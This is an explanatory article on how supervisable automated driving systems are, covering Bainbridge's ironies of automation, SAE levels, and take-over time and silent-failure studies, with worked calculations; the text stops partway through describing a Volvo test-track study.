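# Supervisability of automated systems: when a human overseer can catch and correct a fault in time

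## What it means for an automated system to be supervisable

Supervisability is how likely a human overseer is to catch and correct an automated system's faults before they cause harm, given how and when the system fails. The idea comes from automated driving. For example, one car might steer itself and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but never stop at red lights. Its driver learns this on the first trip and brakes at every red light from then on. A second car stops at nearly every red light. Its driver sees it stop a hundred times in a row, no longer checks, and brakes too late when it runs one. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman considers the second car arguably more dangerous, because nobody is confused about a car that ignores traffic lights altogether.

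A fault here is any behaviour of the system that would cause harm if nobody corrected it, whether a part broke or the software misjudged the scene. The car that never stops therefore produces a fault at every red light, and it avoids harm only because its driver hardly ever misses one. Suppose, for illustration, that each car meets 10,000 red lights. The car that never stops produces 10,000 faults, and if its driver misses one in 10,000, it runs one light. The other car fails at one light in a thousand, so it produces ten faults, and if its driver misses half of them, it runs five lights. The second car runs five times as many red lights despite producing a thousandth as many faults. To match the first car, its driver would have to catch nine of the ten faults.

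Supervisability is a joint property of the system's behaviour, its interface and the person supervising it. If a careful driver and a careless one exchanged cars, each would probably behave much as the other had after a few weeks, because drivers learn from their car what to watch for. The system's behaviour sets the outer limit. If a car swerves faster than anyone can turn the wheel back, even a diligent driver cannot correct it, and Koopman counts such swerves as design defects for which nobody should blame the supervisor. The interface matters where a limit is hard to see. A driver cannot easily tell when haze has thickened into fog that defeats a camera, so a car that detects the fog, warns of it and hands over in an orderly way is easier to supervise than one that simply starts to drive badly. The person's knowledge also matters. Koopman gives the example of a perception system that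 can read vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones, a limit that an ordinary driver might never grasp.

### Where the term comes from

The term goes back to work on road testing by Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies that develop self-driving cars try out unfinished versions on public roads with a test driver, or safety driver, at the wheel, and other road users bear part of the risk. Koopman and Osyk set out what a company should have to show in its safety case, the structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. They give three conditions:

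1. The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
2. The supervisor manages the failure adequately.
3. The failure profile of the vehicle is compatible with effective human supervision.

A company can use shorter shifts and a driver-facing camera to keep test drivers alert, and training to prepare them to handle failures. Compatibility is a requirement on the vehicle, so a company with excellent test drivers can still fail to meet it if faults come too suddenly for anyone to correct, or so rarely that even a good driver has stopped expecting them.

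Koopman and Osyk treat the driver and the test vehicle as one combined system. The failure rate that an outside observer would see then includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the share of those failures that the supervisor does not correct. It can also include crashes that the supervisor causes by grabbing the wheel when nothing was wrong. If the share of uncorrected failures stayed constant, every improvement in the automation would translate directly into safety on the road. Koopman and Osyk argue that it does not stay constant, and that a supervisor's job gets harder as the automation matures. They add that a similar analysis could apply to cars sold to the public.

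*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) repeats the requirement of a compatible failure profile, but the system it presents, which detects inattention using sensors on the driver and the vehicle, helps meet the alertness condition. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) applies the term "supervisability" to a stream of merging traffic overseen by a pool of supervisors. In that setting, supervisability fell as more automated cars needed watching and recovered when those cars helped one another merge. Preventing the need for supervision helped more than adding supervisors.

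### What each level asks of the person

SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and they differ in what they require of the human. The newest edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) is accompanied by short descriptions of the levels, which SAE cautions are not the formal definitions. In these descriptions, a Level 2 feature supports the driver with both steering and speed, while the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. A Level 3 feature drives by itself under defined conditions (the roads, speeds, weather and so on), which engineers call the operational design domain. A human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction of the vehicle.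 A Level 4 feature also drives under defined conditions, but no human needs to take over to keep the risk down.

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road. According to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this user only has to be receptive to a request to intervene, or to a relevant failure in the vehicle, and respond in good time. People often assume that the user should also notice a pedestrian whom the system has missed, but that is the duty of a Level 2 driver.

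The levels describe roles, which people may fail to perform. Under the definitions in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE, 2021), a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A feature's level therefore determines who should be watching, but not whether watching can work. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) applies this point to Level 2, where the driver does whatever the automation does not, decides when using it is appropriate, and takes over the entire task immediately when required. The definition assumes that these remaining tasks form a complete and coherent job that a person can do. *Unsafe At Any Level* objects that many of the tasks are hidden from the driver and depend on one another, so the driver is unlikely to know when the system should be switched off. The objection does not rule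 out a safe Level 2 feature, but it does mean that someone has to show, for each feature, that the driver can do their part.

The question applies to a growing amount of supervised driving. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes carmakers shifting away from Level 3, where the manufacturer is liable, towards "Level 2+", an informal name for advanced Level 2 features for which the driver stays responsible. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revision of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Koopman notes that an advanced Level 2+ car might be indistinguishable in practice from a driverless taxi, except that its manufacturer declares a human responsible. Such a car resembles the example of the car that stops at nearly all red lights.

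### Announced and silent faults

Some faults come with a take-over request, a signal for the person to resume control, but others come with no warning. A Level 2 system is not required to warn of a problem, and often it cannot. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) concentrates on cases in which the system's model of its surroundings, or its plan, does not match the actual hazard on the road. If the system has failed to detect a lorry across its path, for example, it has no basis for issuing a request, and only the human can detect the fault.

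After a take-over request, the driver knows that something is wrong and must find out what, but when a fault is silent, the driver must first notice it by comparing the car's behaviour with the road. *From Awareness to Intent* reports an earlier experiment in which lane-keeping failed silently, and drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of the lane more often. The paper also reports that projecting the car's planned path on the windscreen improved take-overs, presumably because the driver could then see a bad plan before the car carried it out.

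### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that good automation makes for poor supervision is much older than automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, aircraft cockpits. She argues that a designer may see the human operator as unreliable and want to remove him, but designers also make errors, which become operating problems. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also still leaves him the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection of duties, and the main ones are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

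Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for a long time can lose this skill and perform like a novice. The process is probably already misbehaving when the operator takes over, so taking over demands more than average skill.

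Taking over also requires knowing what is happening at that moment, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge observes that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in at once must act on minimal information, without that preparation.

Research on vigilance has shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

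The operator has to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. The computer makes decisions faster and takes more factors into account, so nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is a doubtful basis for approving them. Bainbridge calls the task impossible. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

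One of her recommendations, that "automatic systems should fail obviously", applies directly to silent faults. Automatic control tends to hide a developing problem instead, by compensating for it until it is beyond control. If a car steered a little harder each minute to offset a failing component, the ride would feel steady to the driver until the steering reached its limit.

Bainbridge argued mainly from observation and other people's studies, and ran no test of her own. Some experimental evidence supports part of her case. Barry Strauch, who retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed her influence in 2017. His *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* cites work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored its automation. As the title suggests, Strauch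 thinks the problems remain. Her argument, which was about plants, doesn't apply exactly to cars. Some faults should be easier to spot in a car, because the driver can see the road directly while a plant operator depends on instruments. But plant operators are trained and can often take several minutes to work out what is wrong, and hardly any driver has that long.

### Neighbouring terms

In the car safety standard ISO 26262, controllability is the ability to avoid harm in a given hazardous event through the driver's timely reaction. Supervisability also covers how a long, uneventful drive before the event has affected the driver. Intervenability is whether the person has the means to step in at all. A brake pedal that overrides the automation provides those means, even if the driver is asleep. Meaningful human control, a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, is a moral standard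 under which the system should respond to human moral reasons and people should be able to trace how it reached a decision.

### Three senses of timing

Whether a supervisor rescues the situation depends on "when" the system fails, and the word covers three separate things.

A supervisor can correct a fault in time only if the time needed is no longer than the time available. The time available runs from the onset of the fault to the last moment at which a correction still prevents harm. The time needed runs from the same onset until the supervisor's correction takes effect. If a driver needs four seconds, raising the time available from three seconds to five allows the driver to prevent the harm, but raising it from one to two or from ten to twelve makes no difference. Bainbridge concluded that when failures unfold within a few seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic,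 and that if an automatic response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

Doubling the interval between faults halves their number, but the supervisor may then miss a larger share of them. The harm may therefore fall by less than half or even grow, as it did with the red lights.

A driver's readiness for a fault also depends on how long they have been watching during that trip and how many months or years they have used the system. Bainbridge's half-hour applies to a single spell of watching. Koopman describes a slower change, in which new users are attentive at first and then settle into a level of trust based on how the feature has behaved. The same driver can therefore be ready for a fault one day and unprepared for an identical one on another, even with the same few seconds to respond. The decline may not be steady, and most of it could come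 early.

All three appear in Koopman's example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and then drives through the thousandth. The driver has perhaps two or three seconds to react, has not seen such a fault before, and stopped watching for one long ago. A warning tone a few seconds before the junction would give the driver more time, but it would not restore the habit of checking, and the car can sound it only if it has detected the stop sign.

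## The time a fault leaves and the time a driver needs

A car's camera could mistake an old road marking for the edge of the lane, so that the car starts to follow it. The fault begins as soon as the steering departs from the correct path, but the car has hardly moved off course by then, and nobody on board could notice. A little later it has drifted far enough for an attentive driver to see. The driver then has to recognise the drift as a fault, since the car might only be keeping clear of a lorry, and choose between steering, braking and waiting. Then the driver has to move their hands or feet, and the car has to respond, which is not immediate because the tyres take a moment to build up sideways force. All these steps count towards the time needed, and the time available may run out during any of them.

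The time needed varies from driver to driver, and from one occasion to the next for the same driver. For a single fault, supervisability is therefore a probability:

supervisability = P(time needed < time available)

For the same group of drivers, this probability follows an S-shaped curve as the available time increases, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Hardly anyone can respond within the first few tenths of a second, so a little more time at that end helps almost no one. Most responses then arrive close together, so each extra tenth of a second lets many more drivers succeed. After that, only the slow responses remain, and extra time again adds little.

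### A drift out of the lane

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m of room on either side. If a fault pushes it sideways with a constant acceleration a, it moves ½at² in t seconds. It reaches the lane line when ½at² = 0.9, which gives t = √(1.8/a).

We assume the time a driver needs follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The median is 1.5 s and sigma (the spread on a logarithmic scale) is 0.4, so about two-thirds of responses take between 1.0 and 2.2 s. These values are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

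| Sideways acceleration | Time to reach the line | Drivers who act in time | Drivers in time if they must also stop the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² (a violent swerve) | 0.77 s | 5% | under 1% |
| 1 m/s² | 1.34 s | 39% | 26% |
| 0.2 m/s² (a gentle drift) | 3.0 s | 96% | 95% |

The swerve is fifteen times as strong as the gentle drift but leaves the driver about a quarter as much time, because the time is inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration. That reduction is enough to move from the top of the S-shaped curve, where nearly all drivers act in time, to the bottom, where almost none do. Another half second would raise the share who act in time from 39% to 70% for the middle fault, but only from 96% to 98% for the gentle drift.

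The third column leaves out the time it takes to stop the sideways motion. A car accelerating towards the line picks up sideways speed, so it keeps moving that way for a while after the driver starts to steer back. If the driver can accelerate the car back at 3 m/s², the correction has to begin within 0.55 s for the swerve, 1.16 s for the middle fault and 2.90 s for the gentle drift. The last column gives the shares for these shorter deadlines.

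The calculation also uses one response distribution for all three faults, which is probably wrong. If the driver cannot see the drift until the car has moved 10 cm, the fault goes unseen for 0.26 s in the swerve and 1 s in the gentle drift, a third of the time to the line in every case. A driver facing the gentle drift therefore starts later, and may also see less reason to hurry. If the distribution fits the middle fault, it probably makes drivers look too slow for the swerve and too quick for the gentle drift. The calculation also assumes that every driver who recognises a fault goes on to correct it, but some drivers watch a fault unfold without acting.

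### Taking over after a request

Researchers have measured responses to take-over requests far more often than responses to silent faults. In a typical experiment, the driver of a simulated automated car reads or plays a game until a tone sounds, and the experimenters record how long the driver takes to steer, brake or press a button. This take-over time is only part of the time a driver needs to deal with a silent fault. It excludes the time needed to notice the fault and the time between the driver's first deliberate movement and the car being out of danger.

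In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) had 32 BMW employees ride in a moving simulator at 120 km/h while they worked on a visually demanding task on a screen. After about 15 minutes, the car ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash in the lane, and the take-over request sounded at the same moment. Half of the drivers were then 5 s from a collision, and the other half 7 s. In the 15 usable runs with 5 s, drivers braked after 2.06 s on average (standard deviation 0.34 s) and steered after 2.27 s (0.66 s). In the 13 usable runs with 7 s, they braked after 3.10 s (0.66 s) and steered after 3.65 s (1.33 s). Drivers with two extra seconds therefore braked about one second later, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre.

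More warning therefore helps less than the simple S-curve implies. A car travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² has to start braking about 2.1 s before the point of collision to avoid it. Drivers given 5 s of warning thus had roughly 2.9 s to begin braking, and those given 7 s had roughly 4.9 s. With 5 s of warning, the average driver beat this deadline by 0.9 s, or 2.5 standard deviations. With 7 s, the margin doubled to 1.8 s, but response times also varied more, so the margin was only 2.8 standard deviations. If response times had been the same as with 5 s, the margin would have exceeded eight standard deviations. The groups of 15 and 13 drivers are too small for these ratios to be precise, but the extra time clearly changed how drivers responded.

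Drivers can also gain time by braking, which slows the approach and leaves longer to decide whether to change lanes. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, more drivers braked when the warning was short. The length of the warning depends on how far ahead the car can detect the problem. At 120 km/h a car covers 233 m in 7 s, so a 7-second warning of a stationary obstacle requires sensors that recognise it from at least that far away.

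In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. A voice asked 26 drivers in a stationary simulator to take over at 70 mph, but only once they felt safe to do so. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) reports the times from the same experiment. The median was 4.57 s for drivers with nothing else to do (range 1.98 s to 25.75 s) and 6.06 s for drivers who had been reading a magazine (range 3.18 s to 20.99 s). Eriksson also reviewed 25 earlier papers, most of which put drivers under time pressure, and found a median of 2.47 s.

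Drivers in that simulator may not have needed 25 s, since a driver without a deadline can choose to finish reading a paragraph before responding. A response within 2 s of a crash warning shows how fast people can move when they must, but it is weak evidence of how long they need to take over well. There is also a limit to how much time pressure speeds people up. In one experiment in Eriksson's review, drivers given a 2-second warning took 4.3 s on average to respond.

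*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis, combining 129 studies. Mean take-over times ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s, as Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) report in *Automation Aftereffects*. The synthesis found that drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment, when they had no device in their hands and no visual task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who had more time generally took over later and performed better, a result of the meta-analysis that Liang (2025) notes in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and that agrees with Gold and colleagues.

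The 2.72 s average covers such different tasks that engineers cannot design to it as a human constant. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) conclude in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* that no threshold for a safe take-over time is universally accepted. They consider the 10 s that UN rules require of Level 3 systems often sufficient for a driver coming from an undemanding task, but warn that a sudden obstacle, city traffic or an absorbing task may require more time.

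### Silent failures

In one experiment that Eriksson describes, the automation failed just as the car in front braked. Drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead, took 2.13 s on average to brake, and drivers whose car also steered for them took 2.48 s. People driving by hand respond to sudden braking in about one second. In an older experiment, more than a third of the drivers did not regain control after their adaptive cruise control failed.

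These experiments tested only one or a few kinds of failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) varied the severity of the failure systematically. Its participants were 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds, in a stationary simulator where a car drove itself round a bend at 8 m/s (18 mph) on a road 3 m wide. Some seconds into each 15-second run, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift towards the edge. The driver had to keep the car on the road, and took control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. Without a correction, the most severe of the 28 failure conditions would have taken the car off the road after 2.2 s, and the mildest after almost 20 s. Each person completed 192 runs, half of them while listening for target letters and counting them.

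A constant steering error at constant speed has much the same effect as the constant sideways acceleration in the lane-drift calculation. Four of the failures occurred repeatedly, with calculated accelerations of about 0.04 to 0.8 m/s². Most of the experiment therefore involved faults with accelerations at the low end of the table above.

For each additional second a fault left, drivers took over about 0.64 s later and kept about 0.36 s as extra margin. On the line Mole and colleagues fitted to the data, a driver with 2.2 s available took over after about 1.1 s, and one with 4.7 s after about 2.7 s. Drivers with a fixed reaction time would have kept all of the extra time as margin, while drivers who always waited until the car was, say, one second from the edge would have kept none. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up the error they see over time, so a small error has to last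 longer than a large one before they correct it. Responses to milder faults also varied more, roughly in proportion to the time available.

The drivers left the road in only nine runs, about 0.25% of the total. The listening task made them start correcting later, which reduced their margin by about 0.1 s, and it made their first steering correction about 12% smaller for the same degree of urgency. Both effects are small, but they occurred even though the task left the drivers' eyes free to watch the road.

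Because drivers so rarely failed to correct the fault, Mole and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate drivers they had not tested. They counted a take-over as too late if the car was less than 0.5 s from the edge. With 2 s available, 1.3% of the simulated faults ended with the car outside the lane, or 4.4% with the listening task. With more than 4 s, the figures were about 0.5% and 1.5%. The figures did not keep falling as the faults became still milder, which seems to contradict the S-curve. Mole and colleagues attribute this to the model's assumption that responses keep becoming more scattered indefinitely, which they consider implausible.

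Faults that leave about 2 s could easily occur on ordinary roads. If a car goes straight on at a bend, it accelerates sideways relative to its lane at v²/r, where v is its speed and r is the radius of the bend. This acceleration is 1.4 m/s² at 60 mph on a rural bend with a radius of 500 m, and Mole and colleagues calculate that the car reaches the edge of the lane after 1.6 s. At 70 mph on a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 m, it reaches the edge after 2.7 s. They treat the car as a single point in the middle of the lane. If there is 0.9 m between the side of the car and the line, the side would reach the line after about 1.1 s on the rural bend and 1.9 s on the motorway.

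### The slow end of the distribution

In the lane-drift example, drivers need 1.62 s on average, slightly more than the median because some drivers are much slower than most. A fault that left 1.62 s would be too fast for about 42% of drivers. It would have to leave 2.9 s to give 95% of them enough time, and 3.8 s to give 99% enough. If the spread (sigma) rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while the median stayed at 1.5 s, the share of drivers who are too late for the 3-second drift would triple, from 4% to 12%.

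In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) caution that their meta-analysis compared the mean times of whole groups, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that the drivers who collide are outliers in the distribution. Groups with a slower mean also tended to have a wider spread, so a condition that slows the average driver should worry a designer more than the change in the average suggests. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite the same long tail of slow drivers as a reason not to design for the average driver, which would leave out a large part of the driving population.

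Some slow responses come from small difficulties with the controls. Pipkorn and colleagues tested 17 Volvo employees on a test track, who had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 s to take over. After 14 minutes of automated driving, four drivers let go too early and had to try again. The mean take-over time was 3.53 s (standard deviation 1.18 s) with these four and 3.12 s (0.91 s) without them. Pipkorn and colleagues think the four had probably forgotten to hold the buttons, or had clicked them out of habit, as drivers do with cruise control. They expect that a simple click, or letting drivers take over by steering or braking, would help.

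Choosing quick drivers might help somewhat when a company hires test drivers, but a manufacturer that sells cars to the public can't select who drives them. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, differences between people accounted for about 35% of the spread in safety margins, and variation within the same person for about 61%. Someone who was quick on one run could be slow on the next, so a selection test would miss much of the risk. Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined two simulator experiments in which drivers received take-over requests and found a larger role for the individual. Take-over time and braking depended strongly on who was driving, although the time left before a collision hardly did.

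### Acting before understanding

A driver can take the wheel quickly without knowing what is around the car. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. The neighbouring lane was empty, but a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision with either length of warning. With the shorter warning, three drivers were overwhelmed and made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

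The drivers also handled the car roughly. Gold and colleagues recorded the highest combined acceleration from steering and braking, both for these drivers and for a separate group who had been driving by hand when the crash came into view. With 5 s, it averaged 6.8 m/s² after automated driving and 2.9 m/s² after manual driving. With 7 s, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². The automated group with 7 s had more time left after their first reaction than the manual group with 5 s, yet their peak acceleration was about twice as high. They had presumably used part of their time to work out what was happening, which the manual drivers already knew.

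Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured how long people take to understand a traffic scene. In one experiment, 34 people watched traffic clips of 1 to 20 s and then placed the cars they remembered on a plan of the road. They judged the number of cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 s. In another, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill, and then chose whether to brake, evade to the left, evade to the right or leave the automation in control. Even after 9 s, they chose correctly in only 75% of the hazardous scenes. In the 1-second clips, the hazard ahead kept them from checking the rear-view mirror.

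Lu's participants sat at a screen with no car to control, so the results don't translate directly into the time a driver needs on the road. But they had the advantage of watching from the start, while a driver may first have to look up from a phone. In the test-track experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, most drivers looked at the dashboard display before they looked at the road.

How much a driver has to understand also depends on the fault. Steering back into one's own lane requires little knowledge of the traffic behind, so a quick response to the drift in Mole and colleagues' simulator was usually a good one. To escape into the next lane, however, the driver must know whether it is free. Two faults that leave the driver the same few seconds can therefore differ greatly in supervisability, and measuring only the time to the driver's first movement misses this difference.

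### Simulators and real roads

Most of these results come from simulators, where researchers can stage a crash without hurting anyone. Drivers can react more slowly or more quickly in a simulator than they would on the road. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, the drivers felt no motion and heard no sound from the car, either of which might have alerted them earlier. But they also had no traffic to deal with and little to look at except the road, which might have helped them react faster.

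Newer research has moved into real cars, often with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden human drives while the participant sits in an apparently automated car. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of this research. Drivers on real roads responded faster than drivers in simulators, and they became faster over several rides. After a take-over, drivers needed at least 15 s, several times as long as a typical take-over, before they watched the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving.

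Drivers in the test-track study by Pipkorn and colleagues also did better than those in most simulator studies. They followed another car at 60 to 70 km/h towards a mock road-work zone marked with cones, and the take-over request came 9 to 11 s before the first cone. Nobody crashed, and drivers began to steer around the cones at about the same time as in manual driving or slightly earlier. But they had practised the course, and the request came several seconds before they could see the cones. In many simulator experiments, including that of Gold and colleagues, the request and the obstacle appear together. Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell whether their drivers did better because the car was real or because they had extra time to prepare.

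People in an experiment also know that something is likely to happen. Bazilinskyy and colleagues drove eight professional driving assessors through real traffic jams in a Wizard-of-Oz car and told them they did not have to watch the road. Most kept watching anyway. This is encouraging for a short ride with experts, but it gives little idea of what a commuter will do after a year with the same system.

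Mole and colleagues' drivers met a steering error in every run, and surprise could change the results greatly. They cite an estimate from the meta-analysis that drivers who face an unexpected take-over request respond about 1 s later than drivers who have already experienced one. When they added that second to their simulated silent failures, more than 75% of the failures on the rural and motorway bends ended outside the lane, compared with 1.3% for a 2-second fault without the delay. The extra second comes from studies of announced take-overs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But even without the delay, by the fitted line, the average driver would take over only 0.9 s before the car left the lane on the rural bend and 1.3 s before on the motorway.

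## Why a watching driver may recognise a fault too late

Drivers in Mole and colleagues' simulator study knew that the steering would go wrong in every run. On the road, a driver supervising an automated car as it approaches a red light does not know whether it will fail to stop. For most of the approach, a car that is going to run the light moves like one that is going to stop, so even an attentive driver may recognise the fault only when little time remains.

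### Waiting for the car to brake

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/2a to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car that normally brakes at 2 m/s² starts braking 48 m before the stop line. An emergency stop at 7 m/s² takes 14 m. Until the car is 48 m from the line, it has done nothing unusual. It covers the next 34 m in 2.5 s, and in that time the driver has to see that it is not braking and apply the brakes. If the car normally brakes at 3.5 m/s², it starts 28 m before the line, and the driver has only 1.0 s. In general:

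time to recognise and respond = (v/2) × (1/normal braking − 1/emergency braking)

Suppose drivers' response times follow the illustrative distribution from the lane-drift example, with a median of 1.5 s. About 90% of drivers would then brake in time in the gently braking car, but only 15% in the other. Both cars have the same brakes and the same fault, so the difference comes from how they drive when they are working properly. The true shares are probably lower for both cars, because a driver has no clear moment to start reacting.

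The time available to the driver is proportional to speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 km/h it falls to 1.5 s for the gently braking car and 0.6 s for the other, so a failure to stop is harder to correct in slow traffic, although a crash does less damage. A slippery road also shortens the time. If the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the driver at 50 km/h has 1.7 s in the gently braking car and a quarter of a second in the other.

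Real cars do not start braking at the same point every time. If a car sometimes starts at 48 m and sometimes at 28 m, a driver who waits until it has clearly departed from its normal behaviour has 1.0 s left, even if the car usually brakes gently. Some drivers may get an earlier clue, such as a green light on the car's screen when the real one is red, but a driver looking at the road could miss it.

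Drivers have reported failures like this on public roads. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, a Tesla feature that the driver must supervise. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reports that the regulator knew of 58 incidents and that the investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The journalist David Shepardson reported that 18 complaints concerned red lights. In some, drivers said that as the car approached the signal, it gave no warning of what it would do. These are the drivers' own accounts, and an inattentive driver has reason to blame the car. NHTSA therefore planned to assess how much time drivers had to respond. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2025) also raised the question of whether the car adequately indicates its intended manoeuvres.

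### Missing actions and wrong actions

A driver feels a push from the seat when the car accelerates for no reason, but a failure to brake leaves the car's motion unchanged, so the driver has to notice that the expected braking has not happened. Such failures are likely whenever the software overlooks an object, because the car then continues as before.

The main visual clue is that the obstacle grows in the driver's view, which researchers call looming. But drivers see some looming on every normal approach. Mole and colleagues describe an experiment by Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers braked later after a silent failure of adaptive cruise control than when they controlled the speed themselves. Computer simulations reproduced the delay when the simulated drivers responded only to looming beyond what they would expect from a working system. Simulations in which drivers took in the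 looming more slowly also reproduced it, so the experiment does not settle why the drivers braked late.

Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013) directly compared missing, weak and wrong actions by adaptive cruise control in *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures*. In a moving simulator, 48 drivers followed 2 s behind another car at about 110 km/h. Each driver experienced two of four faults without warning, each after a drive in which the cruise control worked. In one fault, the driver's car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead. In two others, the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill at 0.4 g (about 4 m/s²), and the driver's car either did not brake or braked too weakly.

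| Fault | Time to collision if the driver did nothing | Drivers who collided | Mean impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted acceleration | 10 s | 0 of 21 | – |
| No braking | just over 5 s | 3 of 22 | 82 km/h |
| Weak braking | 8 to 9 s | 9 of 21 | 36 km/h |

Drivers had roughly three seconds longer to react when the car braked weakly than when it did not brake at all, yet three times as many of them collided. Nilsson and colleagues believe that drivers felt the car begin to slow, assumed the system was working, and realised too late that it was not slowing enough. With groups this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Some contrary evidence also comes from an earlier simulator study that they cite, in which all 16 drivers took over and avoided a collision when the cruise control reached its braking limit of 0.28 g.

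Weak braking also made the crashes milder. Crash energy grows with the square of the speed, so an impact at 36 km/h has about a fifth of the energy of one at 82 km/h. The average crash energy per fault was therefore lower with weak braking, even though more drivers crashed. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that it would be safest for the system to brake as hard as it still can while making the driver aware of the failure.

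It is less clear whether drivers handle wrong actions better than missing ones. Nobody collided after the unwanted acceleration, but drivers had twice as long to respond as when the car failed to brake. In two older experiments that Nilsson and colleagues cite, 33% of drivers collided after an unwanted acceleration, and 30% collided when the cruise control did not slow the car at all.

### Sudden and slow faults

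A sudden fault is easy to notice but may leave the driver too little time to correct it, while a slow one leaves more time but may go unnoticed or seem not worth correcting. In the remaining fault Nilsson and colleagues tested, the vehicle ahead gradually sped up to 150 km/h, and the driver's car followed it past the 110 km/h limit that the cruise control should have kept. Eight of 22 drivers did nothing for 30 s. The others braked or switched the system off, on average 15 s after the car passed the limit. The gap to the vehicle ahead stayed the same throughout, so some drivers may have noticed the speed and felt no need to act.

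Slow steering faults show a similar pattern. Mole and colleagues cite an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which drivers responded later and less consistently to silent failures on straight roads than on bends, where the car leaves its lane sooner.

Few experiments have varied how abruptly a fault begins. Mole and colleagues always let the steering error build up smoothly over half a second, so that a sudden jump would not give it away. Their experiment therefore does not show whether drivers would notice the same drift sooner if it began with a jerk of the wheel, or later if the error grew over a minute. In about 14% of the 15-second runs, the driver had not taken over by the end, so it is also unclear how long the mildest faults might have gone uncorrected.

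Newer work has not filled this gap. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated run contained a silent failure that put the car on course to hit a motorcycle. The experimenters had told drivers that the system might cause collisions. This design lets researchers compare how people supervise under different forms of control, but the fault is always of the same kind and drivers have reason to expect it.

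### Looking at the obstacle without acting

In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published test-track experiments on what drivers do when they keep watching. Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself for half an hour behind another vehicle, mostly at 70 km/h. The vehicle ahead then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about 3 s before the employees' car would reach it. The obstacle had been briefly visible on a bend 14 s before impact.

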